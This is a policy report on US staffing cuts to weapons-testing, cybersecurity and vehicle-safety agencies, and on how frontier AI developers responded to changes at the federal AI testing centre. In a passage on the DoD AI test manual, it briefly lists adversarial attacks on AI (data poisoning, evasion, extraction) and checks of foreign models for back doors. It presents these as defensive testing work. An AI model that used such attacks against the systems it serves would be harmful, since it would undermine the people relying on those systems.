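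The armed services' own test agencies plan and run the operational tests. DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes it oversees, approves their test plans and reports on the results. It oversees weapons whatever technology they contain, so its work came to cover AI as the services built AI into their systems. By October 2023 the office had a chief learning and AI officer, who set out its plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023). Its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies sponsored the research in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024).

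### How testers check a weapon that uses AI

In December 2024 DOT&E issued detailed rules for such tests in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The rules cover operational testing. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that this testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications. An AI system can easily meet its specifications without being useful in combat. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of a system may not match how it performs in operation.

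A made-up example shows why. Suppose the model in a drone spots 90% of the tanks its camera sees and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. In a test with 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it raises 95 alarms, and 90 of them are right. This share, which the manual calls precision, is about 95%. On a battlefield with 100 tanks among 10,000 other vehicles, the same model raises 590 alarms, and only about 15% are right.

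The manual therefore requires an "independent test dataset" that represents real operations. It must not share any examples with the data the developer used, and the testers must keep it from the developer. It must include faulty inputs and conditions that were not in the model's training data, such as snow or a new type of vehicle in the drone's case. The testers then check the model again inside the complete weapon, because shrinking a model to fit the weapon's hardware can change what it does.

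The testers measure whether a system's human operators can predict and interpret what it does, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. A drone that is right 95% of the time could still be dangerous if its operator has stopped checking it.

Live-fire testing has to include adversarial interference, meaning attacks on the AI itself. The manual lists data poisoning (tampering with the training data), evasion (deceiving the finished model, for instance with a painted pattern), and attempts to extract information from the system or learn about it by querying it.

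**Retesting.** A software update can change an AI model's behaviour overnight, whereas a conventional gun stays much the same after testing. A programme's manager must therefore decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the weapon enters service. Testers must also help detect "drift", when the data the model receives in use comes to differ from its training data, and support ways to return to an earlier version.

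The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't cover the language models that frontier developers sell to the Pentagon. DOT&E planned to update the manual once methods for testing the excluded systems had matured, but Hegseth cut the office less than six months later.

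### The May 2025 memo

Hegseth signed the order on 27 May 2025. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He limited the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, including at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service. He ordered layoff notices for everyone else and an end to the office's contractor support, both within seven days. The office could ask for some contractor support back after 60 days. He wrote that the changes would save "more than $300 million per year" but did not show the calculation.

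The review behind the order is not public. The Pentagon told Warren in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Trump set up that January, was involved in the review.

Hegseth made the best case for his approach in a speech that November, when he said he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Waiting years for a better weapon also puts soldiers in danger. Former officials who disliked the cuts agreed that the testing process needed reform, according to *Test subject*, an article on the reorganisation. But Hegseth's argument works only if the tests cause the delay, and his memo gives no evidence of how much time they add.

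### Half, three-quarters or 80%

Early reports, including Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), described a cut of just over half. Later ones put it at about 74% of staff and nearly 80% of the budget. The reports mostly describe the same order but start from different counts. The higher figures come from CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) and *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

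| Who is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff (Military Times) | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian employees (CBS News) | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Filled civilian posts (Breaking Defense) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| All authorised civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |

Military Times arrived at the low figure because it included 12 military staff, whose places Hegseth did not cut, and started from only 82 civilians. On that count, the number of civilians alone would have fallen by 63%. The other sources don't explain why their totals are higher. The 74% in Warren's letter probably comes from the drop from 118 to 30, which is 74.6%.

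None of these staff counts appears to include contractors, but the budget figure does. According to CBS News, the office cost about $377 million to run, so the promised saving of $300 million was about 80% of its budget. Even if each of the 88 civilians CBS counted had cost $250,000 a year, their departure would have saved only $22 million. Most of the promised saving must therefore have come from contracts.

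The 80% figure was also a forecast. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in the magazine Responsible Statecraft, gives the administration's proposed cut for 2027 as two-thirds. The staff cut also shrank later. GAO found that by January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, 64% below the original 126.

### What the smaller office could still cover

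DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the reorganisation does not explain every removal. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, counted 94 removals, including several space and missile defence programmes, from a list of 251, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025).

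Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 with the number of posts in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. The end of the contracts also cut off access to test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit contractor, managed this data for the office.

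GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the testing office would have caught without the cuts. The lack of an example is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because a smaller testing office is also less likely to find such a flaw.

The most telling loss for AI is the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its acting head had sponsored Freeman and Kerr's research, and DOT&E abolished the directorate in the reorganisation, Military Times reported. A new cyber unit regained most of its posts. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* still includes autonomy and AI among the capabilities the office must be ready to test, and the reorganisation did not repeal the manual. The services must follow the manual whether or not a programme is on the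 list, but DOT&E reviews departures from the rules only for listed programmes.

Oversight of fast-track programmes is also weak. In February 2026 the office's list covered 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets the services skip some of the usual steps for buying weapons. Staff feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests. The office's formal mandate does not explicitly include it, a gap that predates Hegseth's memo.

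Congress has pushed back a little. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it told the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, according to Warren's letter. It also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. In May 2026, several months after the spending law passed, Congress still had not received the report.

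### The annual reports disappear

On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, the director of DOT&E, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The restriction came about seven weeks after news that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

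The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. This worry is reasonable in principle. A spy could always read 25 reports of several hundred pages each, but a language model can do it in minutes and match the details against other sources.

This argument is a much weaker reason for removing these reports. They had been public for years, so any serious adversary could already have copies. POGO found that on 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the direct address, and it published its own set of links. Restricting the old reports mainly inconvenienced people who hadn't saved them. The argument applies better to future reports, but the office could already put sensitive details in a classified version.

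The law that governs the office allows the annual report to be classified or controlled only if the director gives Congress an unclassified version, with no restrictions on distribution, at the same time. That provision, as Warren and Norcross quote it, concerns delivery to Congress. Greg Williams of POGO pointed to a separate 2011 law that requires unclassified reports to Congress to be posted online, and told Bloomberg that he couldn't see how the Pentagon could get round it without Congress. Together, the two laws seem to make it hard for the Pentagon to keep a new annual report behind a login. It is less clear whether they also require it to keep a report from 2001 online indefinitely.

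Officials have tried to restrict access to the reports before. They briefly took them down after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still gave news organisations printed copies. The Biden administration tried to restrict the reports as "controlled unclassified information" but backed down under public pressure, according to Lebanon24.

### Objections and the Pentagon's reply

Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, first wrote to Hegseth in June 2025, warning that the staff cuts would cost service members' lives. She and Norcross wrote again that October, estimating that about $74.5 billion in spending was at risk of poor oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In August 2026 they asked him to reverse the cuts, restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Warren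 also accused Henninger of breaking a promise. Henninger had agreed at her nomination hearing that the reports should inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

Some of the doubts came from Trump's own side. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in 2025 that the cuts "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy". Robert Behler, who led the testing office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires.

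Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a $1.5 trillion defence budget. He argued that the cuts would cost more than they saved, because Congress would know less about which weapons to pay for. His main example was Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. He expects its space-based interceptors to do badly in real tests. His argument that Congress would lose information is stronger than his suspicion about motive, since Hegseth also cut staff elsewhere in the department.

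The Pentagon replied that access to the reports is "not restricted for defence partners" and that the move protects national security. The complaint was about public access, which this reply doesn't address. News coverage up to November 2026 doesn't mention any reply to the August letter or any return of the reports.

### Contractors and AI suppliers

No weapons maker or AI supplier appears to have commented publicly on the cuts to DOT&E or on the missing reports, though some had called for faster military buying in general. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells AI software for battlefield analysis, wrote that the country needed a "defense Reformation", and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, published a 7,000-word case for policy changes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Both positions fit Hegseth's aims.

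IDA came closest to objecting. Its president, the retired general Norton Schwartz, called the loss of the work "devastating" in a letter to staff that CBS News obtained. On the record, an IDA spokesman confirmed only that the institute would reduce its workforce.

The companies' silence is poor evidence of what they think. A weapons maker may welcome fewer critical reports, but one that disliked the cuts would have to criticise its largest customer to say so. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth whether industry representatives had helped choose which programmes to remove from the oversight list, and if so, which ones.

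## Cuts at the cybersecurity agency and the road safety regulator

CISA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) each lost between a quarter and a third of their staff after January 2025. Most of those people did not work on AI, but NHTSA's small office for self-driving vehicles lost almost all its staff. CISA, which defends the civilian government's computer networks and helps operators of power, water and telecoms systems defend theirs, took on new AI duties while it was shrinking.

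### What CISA did about AI

CISA's AI work has focused mainly on protecting AI systems from attackers and networks from attackers who use AI. In November 2023 it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on building AI systems securely. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, CISA published a playbook on how AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities involving AI. It kept producing such guidance after the first departures. In May 2025, for instance, CISA and partner agencies issued advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems.

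CISA had also helped test OpenAI's o1, and Trump's order of June 2026 gave the agency a formal role in designing cyber tests for frontier models. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the order put "an awful lot of responsibility on the shoulders of agencies like CISA", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*.

That month CISA also prepared a binding directive on AI and software vulnerabilities for civilian federal agencies. Until then, it had broadly told them to apply every patch as quickly as they could. Andersen said the directive would ask them to rank vulnerabilities by risk and fix the worst first, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Ranking them makes sense if AI tools help attackers find flaws faster than an agency can fix them all.

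It is hard to say how many AI posts CISA lost, because the headcounts that officials and lawmakers have cited don't separate AI work from other work. The nearest evidence is a report by Bhakta (2026), *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, that the dismissed probationary employees included members of CISA's red teams. People who can break into networks are well placed to judge whether an AI model could do the same, but their jobs were not mainly about AI. The cuts therefore weakened an agency that the government now relies on for some AI work, rather than closing an AI safety programme.

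### How many people CISA lost

Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's staff, left the agency in the first months of Trump's second term, according to a June 2025 Axios report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. About 600 accepted a buyout from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Virtually all of CISA's senior officials had left, according to an internal memo.

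Budget proposals count posts, some of which are vacant, while headcounts count employees. The main figures are:

| When | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Employees | About 3,300 |
| May 2025 | Employees | 2,540 |
| Fiscal 2026 proposal | Posts | From 3,732 to 2,649 |
| Latest headcount cited in March 2026 | Employees | 2,389 |
| Fiscal 2027 proposal | Posts | About 867 fewer |
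| November 2026 | New hires | More than 200, with over 400 to follow |

The employee counts, from MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*, show a loss of 911 people, or 28%, slightly less than the "one-third" that Senator Mark Warner and others have cited. Losing a full third would have left CISA with about 2,200 employees. It may have come close to that, because Andersen told Congress in March 2026 that people were still leaving.

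A lapse in funding that shut the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days in 2026 caused those later departures. Andersen testified that only around 40% of CISA's employees were working during the shutdown. On one day, CISA received six resignations from highly technical staff on teams such as threat hunting, which looks for intruders already inside a network. Neither Trump's budget proposals nor the 2025 dismissals caused the shutdown, but the six specialists were harder to spare because CISA had already lost hundreds of people.

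The administration had also made staying at CISA less attractive. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* reported the end of a pay programme that covered nearly half of the agency's employees. The programme was meant to help CISA compete with private employers, but it had problems, including extra pay for people without critical cybersecurity skills. Limiting it to people with those skills would have dealt with the abuse at less risk to recruitment.

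Officials justified shrinking CISA mainly by accusing it of censorship in its work on misinformation and saying it had strayed from protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, said CISA's job was to "hunt and harden systems", according to CPO Magazine's *Trump Proposes $707 Million Cut to CISA’s Operating Budget*. That could justify ending the misinformation work, but it doesn't explain the loss of red-team members, who found weak points in systems so that others could harden them.

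### A hiring drive beside a proposed cut

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration proposed cutting CISA's funding by $385 million and eliminating about 867 posts, according to MeriTalk. CPO Magazine put the funding cut at $707 million. The figures may use different starting points, but it isn't clear which better measures what CISA would lose.

Meanwhile, CISA started hiring. In June 2026 Andersen announced a plan to recruit 329 "mission-critical" employees, with about 180 job offers due that month. Markwayne Mullin, who had succeeded Noem in March, told a House subcommittee on 25 June that he wanted to hire roughly 600 people but did not intend to restore every post, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026). He expected the hiring to take about a year, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director.

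These plans are partly compatible because CISA had many vacancies. By May 2025 it had 109 fewer employees than the 2,649 posts that the fiscal 2026 proposal would have left, so the administration could have eliminated all 1,083 posts it proposed to cut that year and still hired about a hundred people.

The same may be true of the 2027 proposal, although its starting number of posts is less clear. If CISA again started from 3,732, losing 867 would leave 2,865 posts, 476 more than its 2,389 employees. Hiring 600 people would bring its staff to 2,989, which is 124 more than the remaining posts, but departures during the shutdown would have left more posts to fill.

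CISA's managers can carry out the hiring plan with money they already have, but only Congress can enact the proposed budget cut. In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a spending bill that included money for CISA to fill "critical" posts (Federal News Network, *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*, 2026). The shutdown came after that agreement and before the hiring drive began.

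The proposal would cut more than vacant posts. It would also end work that CISA was still doing on election security, workforce development, contact with outside partners and the protection of critical infrastructure. Ending the work on critical infrastructure conflicts with the administration's stated aim of returning CISA to its core tasks, because protecting that infrastructure is one of them.

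Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026 that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states, including hers, through a programme that the administration now wanted to cut. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, would not promise to keep the programme. He said he would first look for gaps in the agency's abilities and ask Congress for money if it needed more.

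LoSapio also said he didn't "necessarily believe more money means more security". An agency can spend money badly, as CISA did with its pay programme. But Slotkin had asked about a particular service that utilities used, and this general point doesn't show that they could do without it.

On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to mission-critical roles and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months. The White House had waived the agency's hiring limits to allow this. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reports that the White House did not say how the hiring would affect total staffing. If all 600 arrived and nobody else left, they would make up about two-thirds of the 911-person drop in headcount.

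Hiring is also slow. In September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance, according to IBTimes UK. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, had warned that former staff would be reluctant to return after officials criticised the agency in public and pushed people out.

Federal News Network reported in June that lawmakers from both parties were worried about a weakened CISA. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, said that depriving the agency of people, resources and leadership put national defence at risk. Former employees also complained, and an unnamed former official told Axios that "we are undoubtedly doing less".

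These objections are poor evidence of what cybersecurity companies thought. The cuts could hurt such companies because they use CISA's threat information, but some also sell services that a utility might buy if CISA offered less help. LoSapio came from the industry, as head of information security at the software company Palantir, but he testified as Trump's nominee, not for the company.

### The office for automated vehicles

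NHTSA deals with AI mainly through self-driving cars. A fully self-driving car doesn't need the agency's approval if it has the controls the law requires for a human driver. A manufacturer needs an exemption to sell one without a steering wheel or pedals, and has to show that the car is as safe as an ordinary one and that the exemption is in the public interest, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025).

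NHTSA's Office of Automation Safety helps set and enforce safety standards for automated vehicles and handles exemptions and legal questions for the companies that build them, according to Jalopnik's *Autonomous Vehicles Are Tangled Up In Red Tape*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

The office had only about seven people before the cuts, several of them on probation because they were new to the federal government, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025) reports that the office lost almost half its staff in February 2025, which probably means three people. Both articles relay a Washington Post investigation.

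More people left over the following months. That summer the Republican-controlled Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that the office had "lost almost all" of its staff (quoted in Mak, 2025, *Driverless cars hit a regulator gap*), and urged the Transportation Department to make hiring there a priority. Jalopnik described the office as empty, but one or two people may have remained.

NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* still lists the office and gives it the job of removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to self-driving technology. The staffing tables cover whole budget accounts, so they don't show whether NHTSA has restaffed the office.

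The first round of cuts was small across the agency as a whole. NHTSA said in February 2025 that it had laid off 4% of its staff, or about 32 people if it still had the 805 employees of fiscal 2024. The Washington Post counted 70 to 80 departures, probably because it included buyouts. The agency lost many more people that summer. Reuters figures published in Insurance Journal showed that financial incentives to leave had reduced its staff by 28%, from 772 to 555.

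In its budget, NHTSA gives 782 full-time equivalents (part-time staff count as fractions) for fiscal 2025, 590 for 2026 and 544 requested for 2027. The last step looks like a further cut of 46, but it isn't one in the usual sense. NHTSA would transfer 59 posts as the Transportation Department centralises support services such as IT, procurement and human resources. It would also gain 13 from counting people hired in 2026 for a full year:

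590 − 59 + 13 = 544

So the request would keep most of the 2025 losses but add few new ones.

### Elon Musk's two roles

The Department of Government Efficiency made the cuts in early 2025, when Elon Musk led it and was also chief executive of Tesla. NHTSA was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, including its role in deadly crashes. The agency also required Tesla and other companies to report crashes involving automated driving, a rule that Tesla had criticised. Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology, according to *Musk’s DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025).

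Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the cuts because "clear conflicts of interest are in play" (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). One of the dismissed engineers told the Washington Post that very few people in the federal government could understand the safety case for Tesla's vehicles, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent".

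NHTSA replied that it had kept the posts critical to its mission and would enforce the law on all manufacturers. It added that the Biden administration had increased its staff by 30% and that it was still "considerably larger" than four years earlier. This was true in February, but its staff later fell to 555, below the roughly 600 it had before the expansion. Its total size was also a weak answer to the engineer's complaint, which was about a few people with rare skills.

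Trump said that Musk's roles did not conflict and that officials would deal with any conflict that arose, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy's *Auto regulatory watchdog loses staff*.

A fairly ordinary explanation for the February dismissals is that Musk's team was removing probationary employees across the government, and the automation office had an unusually large number of them. The available accounts do not show that Musk singled out the office to protect Tesla. Jalopnik suggests that he did, but offers only his dislike of regulation as evidence. Even without proof of intent, the conflict of interest was serious, because a company's chief executive should not have power over the jobs of the people investigating it. NHTSA still had several investigations open into Tesla, Waymo and other companies in July 2025.

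Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that month that his department had not cut any safety-critical employees. That is hard to reconcile with the dismissals in the automation office, unless he did not count work on self-driving car safety as safety-critical. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House Transportation Committee, asked how the department could improve safety "with a decimated workforce".

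### Slower approvals or weaker protection

Self-driving companies were more immediately worried about delays. Mak called the problem a catch-22 because the industry had hoped Trump would remove bureaucrats but needed some of them to approve its vehicles. Jalopnik reported that the exemption process had become very slow after the departures.

NHTSA's reviews of exemption requests were slow long before the staff cuts, though the shortage of staff may have made the backlog worse. General Motors asked in 2018 for permission to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or pedals, and withdrew the request in 2020. Automakers had complained about such delays, and in June 2025 NHTSA announced a simpler process for reviewing exemptions.

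By mid-2026 NHTSA was approving vehicles again. On 30 July it exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from requirements in eight safety standards, including those on brakes and rear visibility. This was the first commercial exemption for robotaxis, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA could evidently still approve vehicles with fewer staff, although a fully staffed office might have granted this exemption sooner.

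The effect on safety is less certain. The conditions NHTSA attached to the Zoox exemption let it issue and update operating permissions as the technology develops. The agency also put $5 million into a three-year consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Both could improve oversight if NHTSA has engineers who can interpret what the companies send.

A month earlier, however, NHTSA had dropped a proposed voluntary oversight programme, AV STEP, as reported in Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Participating companies would have reported data and had outsiders assess their safety processes, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Because the programme had not begun, withdrawing it left existing protections unchanged.

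Truck drivers were among those who wanted closer supervision. Their association, OOIDA, asked for "rigorous oversight, not assumptions or unverified assurances from industry" in a letter that March, quoted in Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

On 8 July, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Reuters that the agency would use its enforcement powers if the interference continued. NHTSA would have about 190 fewer staff for this than in fiscal 2025.

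## How frontier AI developers responded

Of the programmes affected, the testing centre gave frontier developers the clearest reason to object, because it worked directly with them. But none of the six companies considered here (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) appears to have publicly criticised the dismissals of early 2025, the renaming that June or the halt to publication in June 2026. Some publicly supported the centre without mentioning these events, and OpenAI reportedly lobbied for it in private.

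### Four grades of response

A company can praise an agency, and even ask Congress to fund it properly, without objecting when officials cut it. The table therefore uses four grades:

1. Public objection: the company criticises a named cut on the record.
2. Public support: the company backs the agency or its work on the record but doesn't mention the cut.
3. Private lobbying: the company presses officials behind closed doors, and outsiders learn of it only from news reports.
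4. No statement found: neither news coverage nor the company's own publications show a response.

"Unclear" means that too little is known about what a company said, or whether it said anything, to give a grade.

| Developer | Dismissals, early 2025 | Renaming, June 2025 | Publication halt, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public support, for a "reimagined" institute | Unclear | Private lobbying, possibly before the halt; public support a week earlier |
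| Anthropic | Public support | Public support for safety testing, a month later | Public support |
| Google | Unclear; backed related work at Commerce | Unclear | No statement found |
| Microsoft | Public support for NIST | Unclear | No statement found; public support in May |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | No statement found |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No statement found |

The entries for the halt are weak evidence that developers said nothing, since an executive could easily have commented in an interview or a social media post that few people noticed. Private lobbying is probably undercounted too, because the public learns of it only when someone tells a reporter.

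### The submissions of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March. This gave anyone who wanted to defend the AI Safety Institute a convenient opportunity to do so. News of planned dismissals at NIST came out on 19 February, and a much smaller round of dismissals followed on 3 March, before the deadline.

In its submission three days after the dismissals, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on the institute's testing agreements with developers. It also wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and the government to hire specialists and obtain classified computing for those tests. Asking to preserve the institute suggests that it was in danger, so this is the closest any of the six came to objecting in 2025. However,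 the section on testing doesn't mention the dismissals.

Anthropic supported its request with two examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed the company's own findings. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Because anyone could download R1, Anthropic argued, the government needed to be able to test such models quickly, whoever had made them. It added that if evidence showed critical risks, the law should require developers to test for them.

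In OpenAI's submission of 13 March, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The office would coordinate technical standards, share classified warnings about threats, and check foreign models for back doors and malign influence.

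In return, participating companies would get liability protections, including relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law. Lehane told Bloomberg that companies that cooperated with the institute shouldn't have to "go through the state stuff".

Lutnick's mandate for CAISI, less than three months later, closely resembled this proposal. Both included a single point of contact, voluntary agreements, work on standards and a search for back doors in foreign models. OpenAI may not have caused any of this, since Biden's 2024 memorandum had already made the institute industry's main contact, and after R1 the administration would probably have examined Chinese models without a company suggesting it. Still, OpenAI had little reason to complain about the renaming, because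 it came with most of what the company had asked for. The main exception was relief from state laws.

Google was less specific and did not name the institute in the executive summary of its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The summary calls on the government to promote technical standards and security protocols for frontier models, "building on the Commerce Department's leading role" in international standards, and to work with industry on ways to identify national security risks. The institute did this kind of work, but a company could support all of it without caring whether the institute survived.

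Microsoft's filing included support for NIST, the institute's parent agency, whose work ranges from AI to atomic clocks, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* covers Meta, but it is unclear whether Meta mentioned the institute. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists no submission from xAI. This is weak evidence that xAI didn't file one, because no journalist could summarise all 10,068 comments in the official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*.

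The companies' reaction to the renaming itself is less clear. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's focus on "strengthening safety testing and security coordination". CAISI had been renamed over a month earlier, so Anthropic was evidently willing to support federal testing under the new management. In a submission that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was "pleased to see" the plan recognise how critical AI was.

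### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the company's fullest account of what it wanted from the centre. It is dated 2 June and was published just after Trump signed his order on frontier models. The halt to publication became public about a week later, so the blueprint cannot have been a response to it.

The company wanted the government to build up CAISI before giving it large new duties. Its proposals for this first stage were:

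- **Law and money.** Congress would make CAISI permanent, with clear statutory powers and enough funding to test models, write standards and certify outside assessors. OpenAI gave no figure.
- **Rank.** The director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior member of the cabinet.
- **Hiring.** CAISI would recruit quickly and pay competitively, under powers like those Congress gave the CHIPS semiconductor programme. Experts from industry could also serve for limited periods.
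- **Help from other agencies.** Security and scientific agencies would lend staff and data on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- **Classified computing.** CAISI would get secure machines on which to run frontier models.

The last item matters because testers need to know the right answer to judge whether a model gives good advice on building a weapon. For the most dangerous weapons, that answer is secret, so testers cannot put such questions on an ordinary commercial server. Anthropic had made the same request in March 2025.

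Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before public release. CAISI would test each model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards within a period set by law, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose the findings and its response to them.

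This arrangement would require developers to take the test but not to pass it. It would still be a substantial change, because developers can currently decline testing, and because the public would learn the results from the companies even if officials told CAISI to stop publishing them. A company would find it awkward to announce that it had released a model without a safeguard that government testers had recommended.

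The provision on deadlines is a bigger weakness. If CAISI failed to finish testing a model in time because it lacked people, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. Some deadline is reasonable, because without one an understaffed office could hold up releases for months, which would in practice give it the veto that OpenAI doesn't want it to have. But the law could handle missed deadlines in other ways, for example by allowing one extension for a model whose early results looked alarming.

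The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in its analysis of the blueprint that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with every frontier release. A future administration could therefore easily spare developers from testing by dismissing the testers, even with the requirement still in place. This is a realistic concern because, in 2025 and 2026, officials removed a director in four days and Congress held the budget flat while the work grew.

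CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That is about two a month since the first testing agreements in August 2024. However, Commerce's total doesn't distinguish quick checks from full evaluations, and developers often release models within days of each other, which would make a fixed deadline harder to meet than the average suggests.

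OpenAI's plan would also indirectly penalise developers that release unevaluated models, by requiring federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A company that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might therefore be unable to sell it to the government until it was evaluated. This gives developers with federal customers a reason to want a well-staffed testing centre, but it would not affect developers that sell only to the public.

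### Overriding state law

OpenAI's other main request was for federal law to override state laws on the same frontier safety risks. Under this approach, which the company called "reverse federalism", states such as California, New York and Illinois try out rules first, Congress adopts the ones they have in common, and the federal version then replaces the state rules. The federal law would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect model weights and hire an independent auditor every year.

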